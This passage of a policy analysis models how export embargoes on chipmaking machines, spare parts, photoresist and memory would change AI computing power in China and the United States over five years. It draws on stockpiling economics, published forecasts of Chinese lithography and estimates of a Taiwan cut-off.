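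Front-loading can also lead to more front-loading. *Stockpiling and Shortages* (Klumpp and Su, 2024), a paper prompted by the 2020 run on toilet paper, shows that when supply is short and prices can't rise, people who expect a shortage buy more and make it worse. Even a small shortfall can then lead to mild or severe hoarding, depending on what people expect. Buyers of chipmaking parts are in a similar position when a supplier can't quickly make more, except that their rush may also alarm the supplier's government.

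### Surprise against the time needed to align allies

A government that wanted to stop an importer from stocking up before a ban would impose it without warning, but it can do this only for goods it controls. When the United States restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022, Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, pointed out that Tokyo Electron and ASM could make substitutes for some of the machines within months. An importer that loses six months' deliveries of a tool suffers little lasting harm.

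Getting the allies to join took much longer. According to The Diplomat's *The Current State of U.S.-China Chip Competition* (2023), American officials lobbied other countries for months before Japan and the Netherlands agreed to a deal on 27 January 2023. In March, the Dutch trade minister told parliament that the Netherlands would add DUV machines to its control list by the summer, and Japan announced its plans three weeks later. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's China Export Sanctions Came Too Late, Contends Dutch Politician*, Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, then a leading candidate in the Dutch election, said it would probably have been better to act sooner.

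If negotiations delay an embargo by a year and the importer takes delivery of twice what it uses in that time, it gains a year's supply. For a tool that several countries make, the suppliers are usually better off accepting that than having one of them impose a sudden ban, which the importer can get around indefinitely. There is less reason to wait for parts that only one country makes. The Dutch government could in principle stop ASML's own parts overnight, and every month of public debate lets Chinese fabs store more of them. The MATCH Act combines a long public debate with a notice period, so it gives up nearly all surprise in return for a better chance of allied support.

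Repeatedly threatening an embargo without imposing an effective one may be worse than imposing one or making no threats. Alasdair Smith, writing about Western trade with the Soviet bloc, argued that the United States might have put itself in the worst position of all by becoming known for embargoes that didn't work. Companies that expect an embargo invest differently, which changes how exposed they are when one comes. Chinese firms that expect new controls every year have good reason to store parts and find other suppliers, whether or not the controls arrive.

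### Whether firms or the state should pay

*U.S. Strategic Stockpile Policy* (Dresch, 1984) argued that governments should leave stockpiling to private traders. Traders would keep buying until the expected profit in a crisis equalled the cost of holding the stock, which is the holding rule again. A public reserve would lower the crisis prices they could expect, so they would store less, and the country's total stock might hardly grow unless the reserve was very large. Dresch also feared that a large public reserve would hide the cost of a conflict and encourage a riskier foreign policy.

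*Oil supply disruptions and the optimal tariff*, a study from the same period, supports part of this. It finds that government action can't make a country better off if its imports don't affect world prices. China buys enough lithography machines to affect their world price, so that finding doesn't apply to those purchases.

Dresch's case also requires traders to trust that the government won't seize their stocks or cap prices in a crisis, and Dresch admitted they might have good reason not to. The doubt is stronger for AI chips and scanner parts, because a government would want them for its most important projects. If a trader thinks there is an even chance of having to give up the stock at cost, V is worth only half as much.

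A fab that stores parts for its own machines has less to fear, because it gains from keeping the machines running rather than from selling the parts at a high price. In the example above, the spare part would be worth storing even if the fab expected to keep only a tenth of the benefit. Firms can therefore pay for most cheap parts themselves. The state has more reason to pay for expensive modules that many fabs could share, and for stocks meant to last through an embargo of several years, since a private company might go bankrupt before the embargo ended. It could also pay a fab to keep a reserve on site, where engineers can test the parts and use the oldest first.

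### Public reserves today

Existing public reserves mostly hold minerals. CFR's *The Stockpile Gap* lists the focus on raw materials as one of the US National Defense Stockpile's weaknesses. A fab can't use raw tungsten, for example, until a chemical plant has turned it into a very pure gas. In February 2026 the United States also launched Project Vault, a critical minerals reserve run jointly with private companies. Inbound Logistics' *Strategic Stockpiles* describes it as protection for manufacturers against shortages and price swings. China's planned helium reserve is closer to what fabs need.

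Two proposals would spread the cost among allies. Senators Shaheen and Young have proposed a Strategic Resilience Reserve that partner countries could invest in and draw minerals from. *A Multilateral Commercial Stockpile for Critical Minerals* (Stinson, Freymann and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shared, commercially run stockpile. Sharing would reduce the free-riding that Nichols and Zeckhauser found, but it would help little if the partners themselves imposed the embargo. If Japan stopped selling photoresist to the United States, the United States might have trouble drawing on a reserve held jointly with Japan.

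No government appears to have a public reserve of AI chips or of spare parts for chipmaking machines. Under the holding rule, governments should not stockpile the chips, but they have strong reason to stockpile the parts. Some reserves may exist in secret, since a government that feared an early embargo would not want to announce them. Ruhl (2026), who advised the White House on economics until February 2026, argues in *Rethinking Free Trade* that a resilient economy needs both access to critical inputs and the ability to raise production in a crisis. For a country with foreign lithography machines, a stock of cheap spare parts would help with both.

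## Combined estimates for China and the United States

If an embargo began in January 2027, China and the United States would each probably keep most of their AI computing power for the next five years. A simple calculation puts China's computing power after five years at 0.8 to 2.4 times its starting level, and that of the United States at 0.6 to 1.5 times. Either country would still fall far behind others that could keep buying chips.

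### The calculation

A country can finish only as many AI chips each year as its scarcest input allows:

F = min(logic dies, memory, packaging),

with each input measured by the number of chips it would be enough for. The new chips then join those that have survived the year:

K(next year) = (1 − δ) · K(this year) + F.

Effective compute is K multiplied by software efficiency. The table lists the inputs to each step, with computing power in H100-equivalents. Where it gives three values, they are for the pessimistic, middle and optimistic cases.

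| Step | Input | China | United States | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic output | Advanced wafers a month at the start | 40,000 | 20,000 | China: estimated, from conflicting figures. US: TSMC's original plan |
| | Output lost each year without service | 50%, 25%, 5% | Varies by case | Assumed |
| | Photoresist shelf life | Supply continues | 6–12 months | Measured by suppliers |
| | Computing power per wafer | 20 | 41 | Estimated |
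| Scarcest input | Chips the country can finish in a year at the start | 500,000 | Almost none | Estimated |
| Stock | Installed chips at the start | 3 million | 35 million | Estimated for 2025, growth in 2026 assumed |
| Failures | Share of chips lost each year | 9%, 5%, 3% | 9%, 5%, 3% | Assumed, from measured fault rates |
| Software | Yearly gain in efficiency | 1.8-fold or 3-fold | 1.8-fold or 3-fold | Assumed, from wider estimates |

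The middle failure rate is 5 percent rather than 3 because chips would be several years old by the end. China's 3 million is the 2 million it had at the end of 2025 plus Huawei's expected output for 2026 and a small allowance for other chips. The American figure is based on an assumed 2.5-fold growth in the stock in 2026.

Even the 2025 figures are uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, while Epoch's later estimate was roughly 20 million. Such an error would change both countries' totals but have little effect on how fast they grow or shrink.

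### China without foreign machines, parts or servicing

In this scenario, China can no longer buy any foreign chipmaking machines, parts, service, chips or memory, but can still buy materials such as photoresist. In the pessimistic case, its lithography output halves every year. AI chips keep the same share of the country's capacity, so their output halves too.

In the middle case, fabs lose a quarter of their output each year, but the government gives AI chips priority and holds their production at 500,000 H100-equivalents a year. In the optimistic case, local engineers and parts limit the yearly loss to 5 percent. CXMT also converts more of its lines to HBM, using stored and Chinese machines. As a result, AI chip output starts at 600,000 H100-equivalents in the first year and rises by 200,000 each year after that.

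| Case | Years of embargo | Advanced wafers a month | AI chips made that year (H100-equivalents) | Total AI computing power (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 1 | 20,000 | 375,000 | 3.1 million |
| | 3 | 5,000 | 94,000 | 2.8 million |
| | 5 | 1,300 | 23,000 | 2.4 million |
| Middle | 1 | 30,000 | 500,000 | 3.4 million |
| | 3 | 17,000 | 500,000 | 4.0 million |
| | 5 | 9,500 | 500,000 | 4.6 million |
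| Optimistic | 1 | 38,000 | 600,000 | 3.5 million |
| | 3 | 34,000 | 1.0 million | 5.1 million |
| | 5 | 31,000 | 1.4 million | 7.3 million |

In the pessimistic case, China loses 97 percent of its advanced wafer output in five years but only a fifth of its AI computing power, because most of the chips it started with still work.

AI chip production can also stay level while the fabs decline. If China used all 40,000 advanced wafers a month for AI chips, it would have enough logic for 9.6 million H100-equivalents a year, about 19 times what its memory supply allows. So it could lose 95 percent of its logic output before AI chip production fell. That would take about four years if output halved annually, and about ten if it fell by 25 percent annually. By then, China would be making almost no other advanced chips, including phone processors.

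China would have to give AI chips the same priority in memory production, since CXMT's machines would decline too. HBM production would be hard to protect because it needs special equipment, but Huawei could switch to the slower memory in its Ascend 950PR. According to Epoch AI, this chip has 128 gigabytes of memory, or 64 dies of 2 gigabytes each. If a wafer provides 700 good dies, making a million of these chips a year would take about 7,600 memory wafers a month, roughly 3 percent of CXMT's capacity. China could therefore keep making AI chips even after losing nearly all its memory production, though these chips would be worse at generating answers.

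Forecasts that don't assume a full embargo give similar results for the first years. In the middle case, China's output in 2027 is just under 1 percent of Nvidia's, assuming Nvidia's output grows 2.5-fold from the 23 million H100-equivalents expected in 2026. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's share could stay around 1 percent through 2028 if it had only Chinese HBM. The Council on Foreign Relations puts it at 2 percent in 2027.

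The investment research firm Bernstein forecasts that China's supply of AI chips will overtake domestic demand by 2028, according to Wccftech. This sounds far more optimistic, but demand depends on price and on what else customers can buy, so a country could have a surplus of weak chips and still lack the computing power to train a leading model. Bernstein also doesn't assume that China's fabs lose all foreign servicing.

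China would still quickly fall further behind. The United States starts with about 12 times as much computing power. If its stock grew 2.5-fold a year, it would have 26 times as much as China after one year in the middle case and 137 times as much after three. Even in the optimistic case, it would have 108 times as much after three years.

### When Chinese lithography machines could take over

China's fabs would stop declining if domestic machines could replace the imported ones. Forecasts of when this will happen range from 2028 to 2038.

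UBS analysts think Chinese companies will be mass-producing immersion DUV machines within two to five years, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. They compared patents on light sources and lasers and concluded that China's lithography programme was roughly where ASML was in 2004. They expect no viable Chinese EUV machine within a decade. Patents are a limited guide because they don't show whether a machine can run reliably for months.

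AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* predicts a longer wait. It estimates when Chinese-made machines will be in large-scale commercial use for 7-nanometre chips, based on how long ASML and its customers took. One method uses the timeline of the whole industry. The first DUV development machine appeared in 1988, and TSMC began commercial 7-nanometre production 30 years later, in 2018. Adding 30 years to 2002, when the Chinese lithography company SMEE was founded, gives 2032. Counting instead from each company's first machine of a particular DUV type gives 2038.

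The other method compares products. The forecasters think China's most advanced immersion machine in 2025 was about as good as ASML's in 2007. ASML shipped a model that could make 7-nanometre chips eight years after 2007, and TSMC was using such machines commercially 11 years after 2007. At the same pace, China would reach those points in 2033 and 2036.

| Forecast | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
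| UBS | 2028–2031 | Not within a decade |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | Fully domestic by 2030 | Pre-commercial by 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, industry history | 2032–2038 | 2038–2044 |
| AI Futures Project, product comparison | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |

These dates are for different milestones. A factory could be building immersion machines in volume by 2030 while chipmakers were still learning to make 7-nanometre chips with them. The AI Futures Project also relies on the history of one company that had to work out for itself what worked, whereas Chinese engineers can copy known solutions and take imported machines apart. A reasonable estimate for reliable domestic production at 7 nanometres is about 2031 to 2033, though several more years would not be surprising.

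China has already built its first immersion deep ultraviolet lithography machines. Their maker, Shanghai Aishengna, is a state-owned company that combines engineers from SMEE and Yuliangsheng. In late July 2026, The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported that major chipmakers would receive machines in 2026. A day later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that the first five had been delivered.

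SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT are due to test these machines, not use them for volume production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. It reports that the machines can print 28-nanometre features in a single exposure and could reach 7 nanometres by multipatterning, but nobody has published their speed or alignment accuracy. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* says they trail ASML's in performance, reliability and build quality. JP Morgan analysts, quoted by Euronext, stress that volume production depends on "yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs". (Overlay is how accurately the layers line up.)

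If Aishengna delivers the 20 machines planned for 2027 and 20 more each year after that, China would have 100 of them after five years. If each does half the work of an ASML machine, together they would do the work of 50. In the middle case, China's 300 imported machines would by then be doing the work of only about 71, so the Chinese machines would raise the total from 24 to 40 percent of the original capacity.

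A full embargo would put the 2027 target out of reach unless Aishengna had stored enough parts or found Chinese ones. Delays at Japanese parts suppliers have already held this year's output to about five machines, according to Tom's Hardware.

Chinese fabs have also been reluctant to use domestic lithography machines. The AI Futures Project notes that SMEE's 90-nanometre machine has had negligible sales because ASML's machines give higher yield and output. Under an embargo, fabs would have less to lose by trying a domestic machine, and their engineers could find faults on real wafers, which the forecasters consider essential.

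Commentators in China disagree about how bad the wait would be. One quoted by Asia Times says machines without maintenance would enter a "chronic death". Others expect only a brief setback, citing SMEE's SSA800 machine. The SSA800 is weak evidence, because the AI Futures Project finds it exists mostly in statements and industry rumours, and Tom's Hardware says no fab has used one.

In the middle case, China could keep making AI chips until 2037, which is later than most forecasts of when it will have domestic DUV machines. If lithography output halved every year, China could sustain current production only until about spring 2031, even if it gave AI chips full priority. Domestic machines might arrive just in time if UBS's forecast is right, but would arrive too late if the AI Futures Project's is.

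EUV would probably arrive in China too late to affect these five years. In The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026), Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University in South Korea, said a one-off demonstration was possible but a system for volume production was unlikely within ten years. One Chinese research group has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, according to Tom's Hardware, compared with roughly 600 watts in ASML's production machines.

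### The United States without Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan

The United States would start with far more AI chips than China but could complete almost no new ones. In this scenario it loses chips and packaging from Taiwan, along with machines, parts and materials from the Netherlands and Japan. South Korea keeps selling it HBM in the middle and optimistic cases, but not in the pessimistic one.

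Packaging is the limit at first for the United States. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, puts the American share of global revenue from chip assembly, testing and packaging at less than 3 percent. The United States also has few alternatives to Taiwan if China won't package chips for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) estimated that 85 percent of the chips sold by American companies are packaged in Taiwan, China, South Korea or Malaysia.

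TSMC's Arizona fab could keep printing logic dies during this time, but only while it had EUV photoresist, nearly all of which comes from Japan. The photoresist would expire after six to 12 months, and the packaging plants planned in Arizona are not due to start until 2028. The United States would therefore be unable to package the dies it made in 2027, and would no longer be able to make new ones when the packaging plants opened.

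Dies keep for years, so the fab could print as many dies as possible before the photoresist expired and store them. Six months at 20,000 wafers a month would produce enough dies for about 5 million H100-equivalents. The middle case assumes that American plants package these in the second and third years. Developing a replacement photoresist takes about two years, and the fab restarts late in the third year at a quarter of its original output. Its EUV machines would have worn little while idle, but the fab would have to restart them without ASML's help.

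In the optimistic case, DuPont and the Japanese-owned plants in the United States make enough photoresist to keep the fab at half its original output throughout. Engineers keep the EUV machines running at that level with light sources made in California and parts taken from idle machines. Packaging again starts in the second year, and the country finishes the stored dies along with the new ones. In the pessimistic case, the country produces no new AI chips for five years.

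| Case | Years of embargo | Advanced wafers a month | AI chips finished that year (H100-equivalents) | Total AI computing power (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 1 | 0 | 0 | 32 million |
| | 3 | 0 | 0 | 26 million |
| | 5 | 0 | 0 | 22 million |
| Middle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 33 million |
| | 3 | 5,000 | 2.5 million | 35 million |
| | 5 | 5,000 | 2.5 million | 36 million |
| Optimistic | 1 | 10,000 | 0 | 34 million |
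| | 3 | 10,000 | 6.2 million | 44 million |
| | 5 | 10,000 | 6.2 million | 54 million |

These figures count only TSMC's first Arizona fab. Intel's fabs and Samsung's new fab in Texas could add to them if chip designers adapted their products. But those fabs need EUV photoresist too, so they would not help much in the pessimistic case.

In the middle case, the American stock stays almost flat, which would be enough to keep today's AI services running but not to keep the country's lead. On these assumptions, the rest of the world, including China, starts with about 15 million H100-equivalents. If that stock grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach 37.5 million after one year, more than the United States has in any of the three cases.

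An embargo a few years later might do less damage. ITIF says announced fabs could raise the U.S. share of the most advanced chips made worldwide to nearly 30 percent by 2032. Live in the Future, a technology blog, reports that TSMC now plans twelve fabs and its own packaging plants in Arizona, with a target of 100,000 wafers a month in its main cluster, five times the output assumed here. But these plans depend on machines from the countries that would impose the embargo, and larger fabs would use up stored parts and photoresist faster.

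### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the rest of the middle case as it was.

| Change to the middle case | AI computing power after five years (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| **China, no change** | **4.6 million** |
| Fab output halves every year, AI chips have priority | 4.5 million |
| Fab output halves every year, AI chips have no priority | 2.9 million |
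| 9% of chips fail each year | 4.0 million |
| 3% of chips fail each year | 4.9 million |
| Photoresist runs out after a year, with no substitute | 2.7 million |
| AI chip output grows as in the optimistic case | 6.9 million |
| Smugglers bring in 300,000 H100-equivalents a year | 5.9 million |
| China imports 3 million H200s just before the embargo | 6.9 million |
| **United States, no change** | **36 million** |
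| No new AI chips at all | 27 million |
| 9% of chips fail each year | 31 million |
| 3% of chips fail each year | 40 million |
| No replacement for Japanese photoresist | 31 million |
| All of Arizona's original output becomes finished chips from the first day | 72 million |
| Embargo begins a year later, after 2.5-fold growth | 77 million |

If China gives AI chips priority, the rate at which its lithography machines decline barely matters, although the debate over ASML's servicing concentrates on it. Photoresist and memory matter more, and so does a large purchase of chips just before the embargo. Buying 3 million H200s would add as much after five years as the whole increase in Chinese output in the optimistic case.

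When the embargo starts matters most for the United States. One more year of normal growth beforehand would leave it with more AI computing power in 2033 than five years of full production in Arizona would. Arizona's production would matter more in a longer embargo, because the initial stock would keep shrinking.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty to limit AI development, argues that chip sales affect AI development only for a short time, because chips last a few years, while factories can keep producing for many. The conclusion is reasonable for an embargo that lasts a decade, but the original chips matter less over time because other countries' stocks grow, not because the chips stop working. In all of these cases, most of the original chips survive for five years.

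Software affects what a country can do more than any input in the table. If software efficiency improved 1.8-fold a year, it would grow 19-fold in five years, and at 3-fold a year it would grow 243-fold. The table shows effective compute in the middle case as a multiple of its starting level.

| Years of embargo | China, 1.8-fold gains | China, 3-fold gains | United States, 1.8-fold gains | United States, 3-fold gains |
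|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 36 | 5.8 | 27 |
| 5 | 29 | 371 | 20 | 252 |

The highest figures are the least reliable, because no developer has kept up such gains for five years without getting more chips.

### Published estimates of losing Taiwan

Most studies of a Taiwan cut-off estimate the damage to the whole economy, not to AI. Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over the island would reduce first-year output by 6.6 percent in the United States, 11 percent in China, 23 percent in South Korea and 14.7 percent in Japan (Insurance Journal, 2026).

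A confidential 2022 report for the Semiconductor Industry Association predicted that losing Taiwan's chips would cut American output by 11 percent, twice the fall in the 2008 recession, according to a New York Times investigation carried by The Spokesman-Review. *Washington's Nightmare* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the report's figure for China as 16 percent. The Institute for Economics and Peace, in an estimate published by Vision of Humanity, found that a blockade would cause a loss of 7 percent for China and 2.8 percent for the world.

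| Source of estimate | Event | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics | War | −6.6% | −11% |
| Semiconductor Industry Association report | Loss of Taiwan's chips | −11% | −16% |
| Institute for Economics and Peace | Blockade | No figure | −7% |

Bloomberg's estimate of the American loss is smaller than the industry report's, even though a war would also disrupt shipping and financial markets. The two estimates must rest on different assumptions about how easily companies could find other chips or manage without them. The industry report's sponsor also represents companies that benefit from government support for American fabs.

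None of these percentages can be used to estimate the loss of AI computing power. The United States could lose nearly all its supply of new AI chips in the first year while most of its economy carried on with existing equipment. Its installed AI chips would also keep running during a deep recession.

Estimates of relative harm conflict too. Epoch AI's estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States is based on tables of what industries buy from each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, argues that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would hurt Western AI developers and users far more than Chinese ones. Both could be right, because many products made in China contain Taiwanese chips, but China already gets few of TSMC's best AI chips, so it has fewer to lose.

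The effect on the American lead depends on whether other countries still get Taiwan's chips. If an embargo cut off only the United States, other countries would keep receiving them and overtake it within a year. If a war destroyed Taiwan's fabs, nobody would receive new chips from them, and the United States might keep most of its lead for years because it already had so many chips. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* makes a similar argument, with great uncertainty, and points out that China also depends on Taiwan for much of its computing power.

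The same post cites two estimates of how long recovery would take. In one, other companies catch up with TSMC in 20 months, and in the other, the world's processor output falls to the level of the early 2000s for about 15 years. With no new chips and 5 percent annual failures, the American stock would fall from 35 million to 32 million H100-equivalents in 20 months and to 16 million in 15 years. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, thinks replacing Taiwan's fabs in the United States would probably take decades.

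Another forum post, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, simulates a race between a leading American AI developer and a Chinese one. Each month's research progress is the square root of the developer's computing power, so four times as many chips give only twice the progress. In one run, China steals the American company's model and then invades Taiwan in March 2026, leaving the American lead at only three months. The simulation is simple and its inputs are invented, but it shows why a large advantage in chips might give only a small advantage in time.

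### If AI speeds up repair and substitution

All of these cases assume that engineers learn to replace foreign suppliers at something like the historical pace. AI could make them faster, but only at the parts of the work that don't depend on slow physical tests. If replacing a supplier normally takes T years, physical testing takes up a fraction g of that, and AI makes everything else a times as fast, the new time is

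T · [g + (1 − g)/a].

Suppose a domestic immersion machine would normally take eight years. If half of that time is physical testing and AI does the rest ten times as fast, it would take 4.4 years. If testing is 80 percent of the time, it would take 6.6 years. In the first case, even infinitely fast AI could not reduce the total below four years unless it also reduced the need for tests.

The AI Futures Project thinks much of the research would still depend on physical experiments with processes and materials, but that AI could reduce this burden. Better simulations could replace some experiments, automated laboratories could run more of them, and AI researchers could learn more from each. Coding agents could already help, since EUV machines rely on millions of lines of code. The forecasters are very uncertain how much AI would help and do not quantify it.

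AI might help with repair sooner than with manufacturing. An AI system that had read a machine's manuals, logs and repair records could suggest causes for an unfamiliar fault, a job ASML's specialists would otherwise do. Forethought imagines superintelligent systems telling workers in Germany how to build new technology in their existing factories, and such systems could guide field engineers in the same way. The engineers would still need parts. Even if an AI system could identify a worn laser chamber in seconds, a factory would have to make the replacement to very fine tolerances.

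China has a lot of equipment for AI systems to study. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei has bought more than $9 billion of tools, partly to reverse-engineer them. In a separate project to build an EUV machine, about 100 recent graduates were taking apart and reassembling components, according to Reuters reporting cited by the AI Futures Project. AI could help such teams turn measurements into designs. It would help less with knowledge that nobody has written down, such as how to polish a lens or adjust a coating process, much of which China would have to learn by trial and error.

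For an embargoed country, speeding up photoresist development might be more valuable than speeding up lithography, because it could prevent a halt in production. Developing a photoresist usually takes two years, and a stock can last one. If AI made everything except physical tests ten times as fast, development would take less than a year, as long as the tests made up less than about 44 percent of the original time. The United States could then keep its EUV fabs running from stored photoresist until an American product was ready, though it would still need the raw ingredients.

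Chip design is easier to speed up because most of it happens on computers. Adapting an Nvidia design to Intel's factories usually takes a year or more, and AI might do it much faster. Engineers would still have to wait about three months for the first wafers, then package and test the chips, and repeat the process if they found a serious mistake.

China could also gain from AI without making new hardware. Epoch AI says Huawei's chips do less useful work than their rated speed suggests because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. If AI-written software raised the average use of China's Ascend chips from 30 to 40 percent of their rated speed, they would do a third more work. In the middle case, that would be worth roughly as much in the first year as two years of new chips.

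The United States would have more computing power for this work, and it has many of the leading AI developers. China has more of the factories, toolmakers and engineers needed to test what the AI systems propose. Which advantage matters more depends largely on g. If physical testing takes up most of the time, China's advantage would probably matter more.
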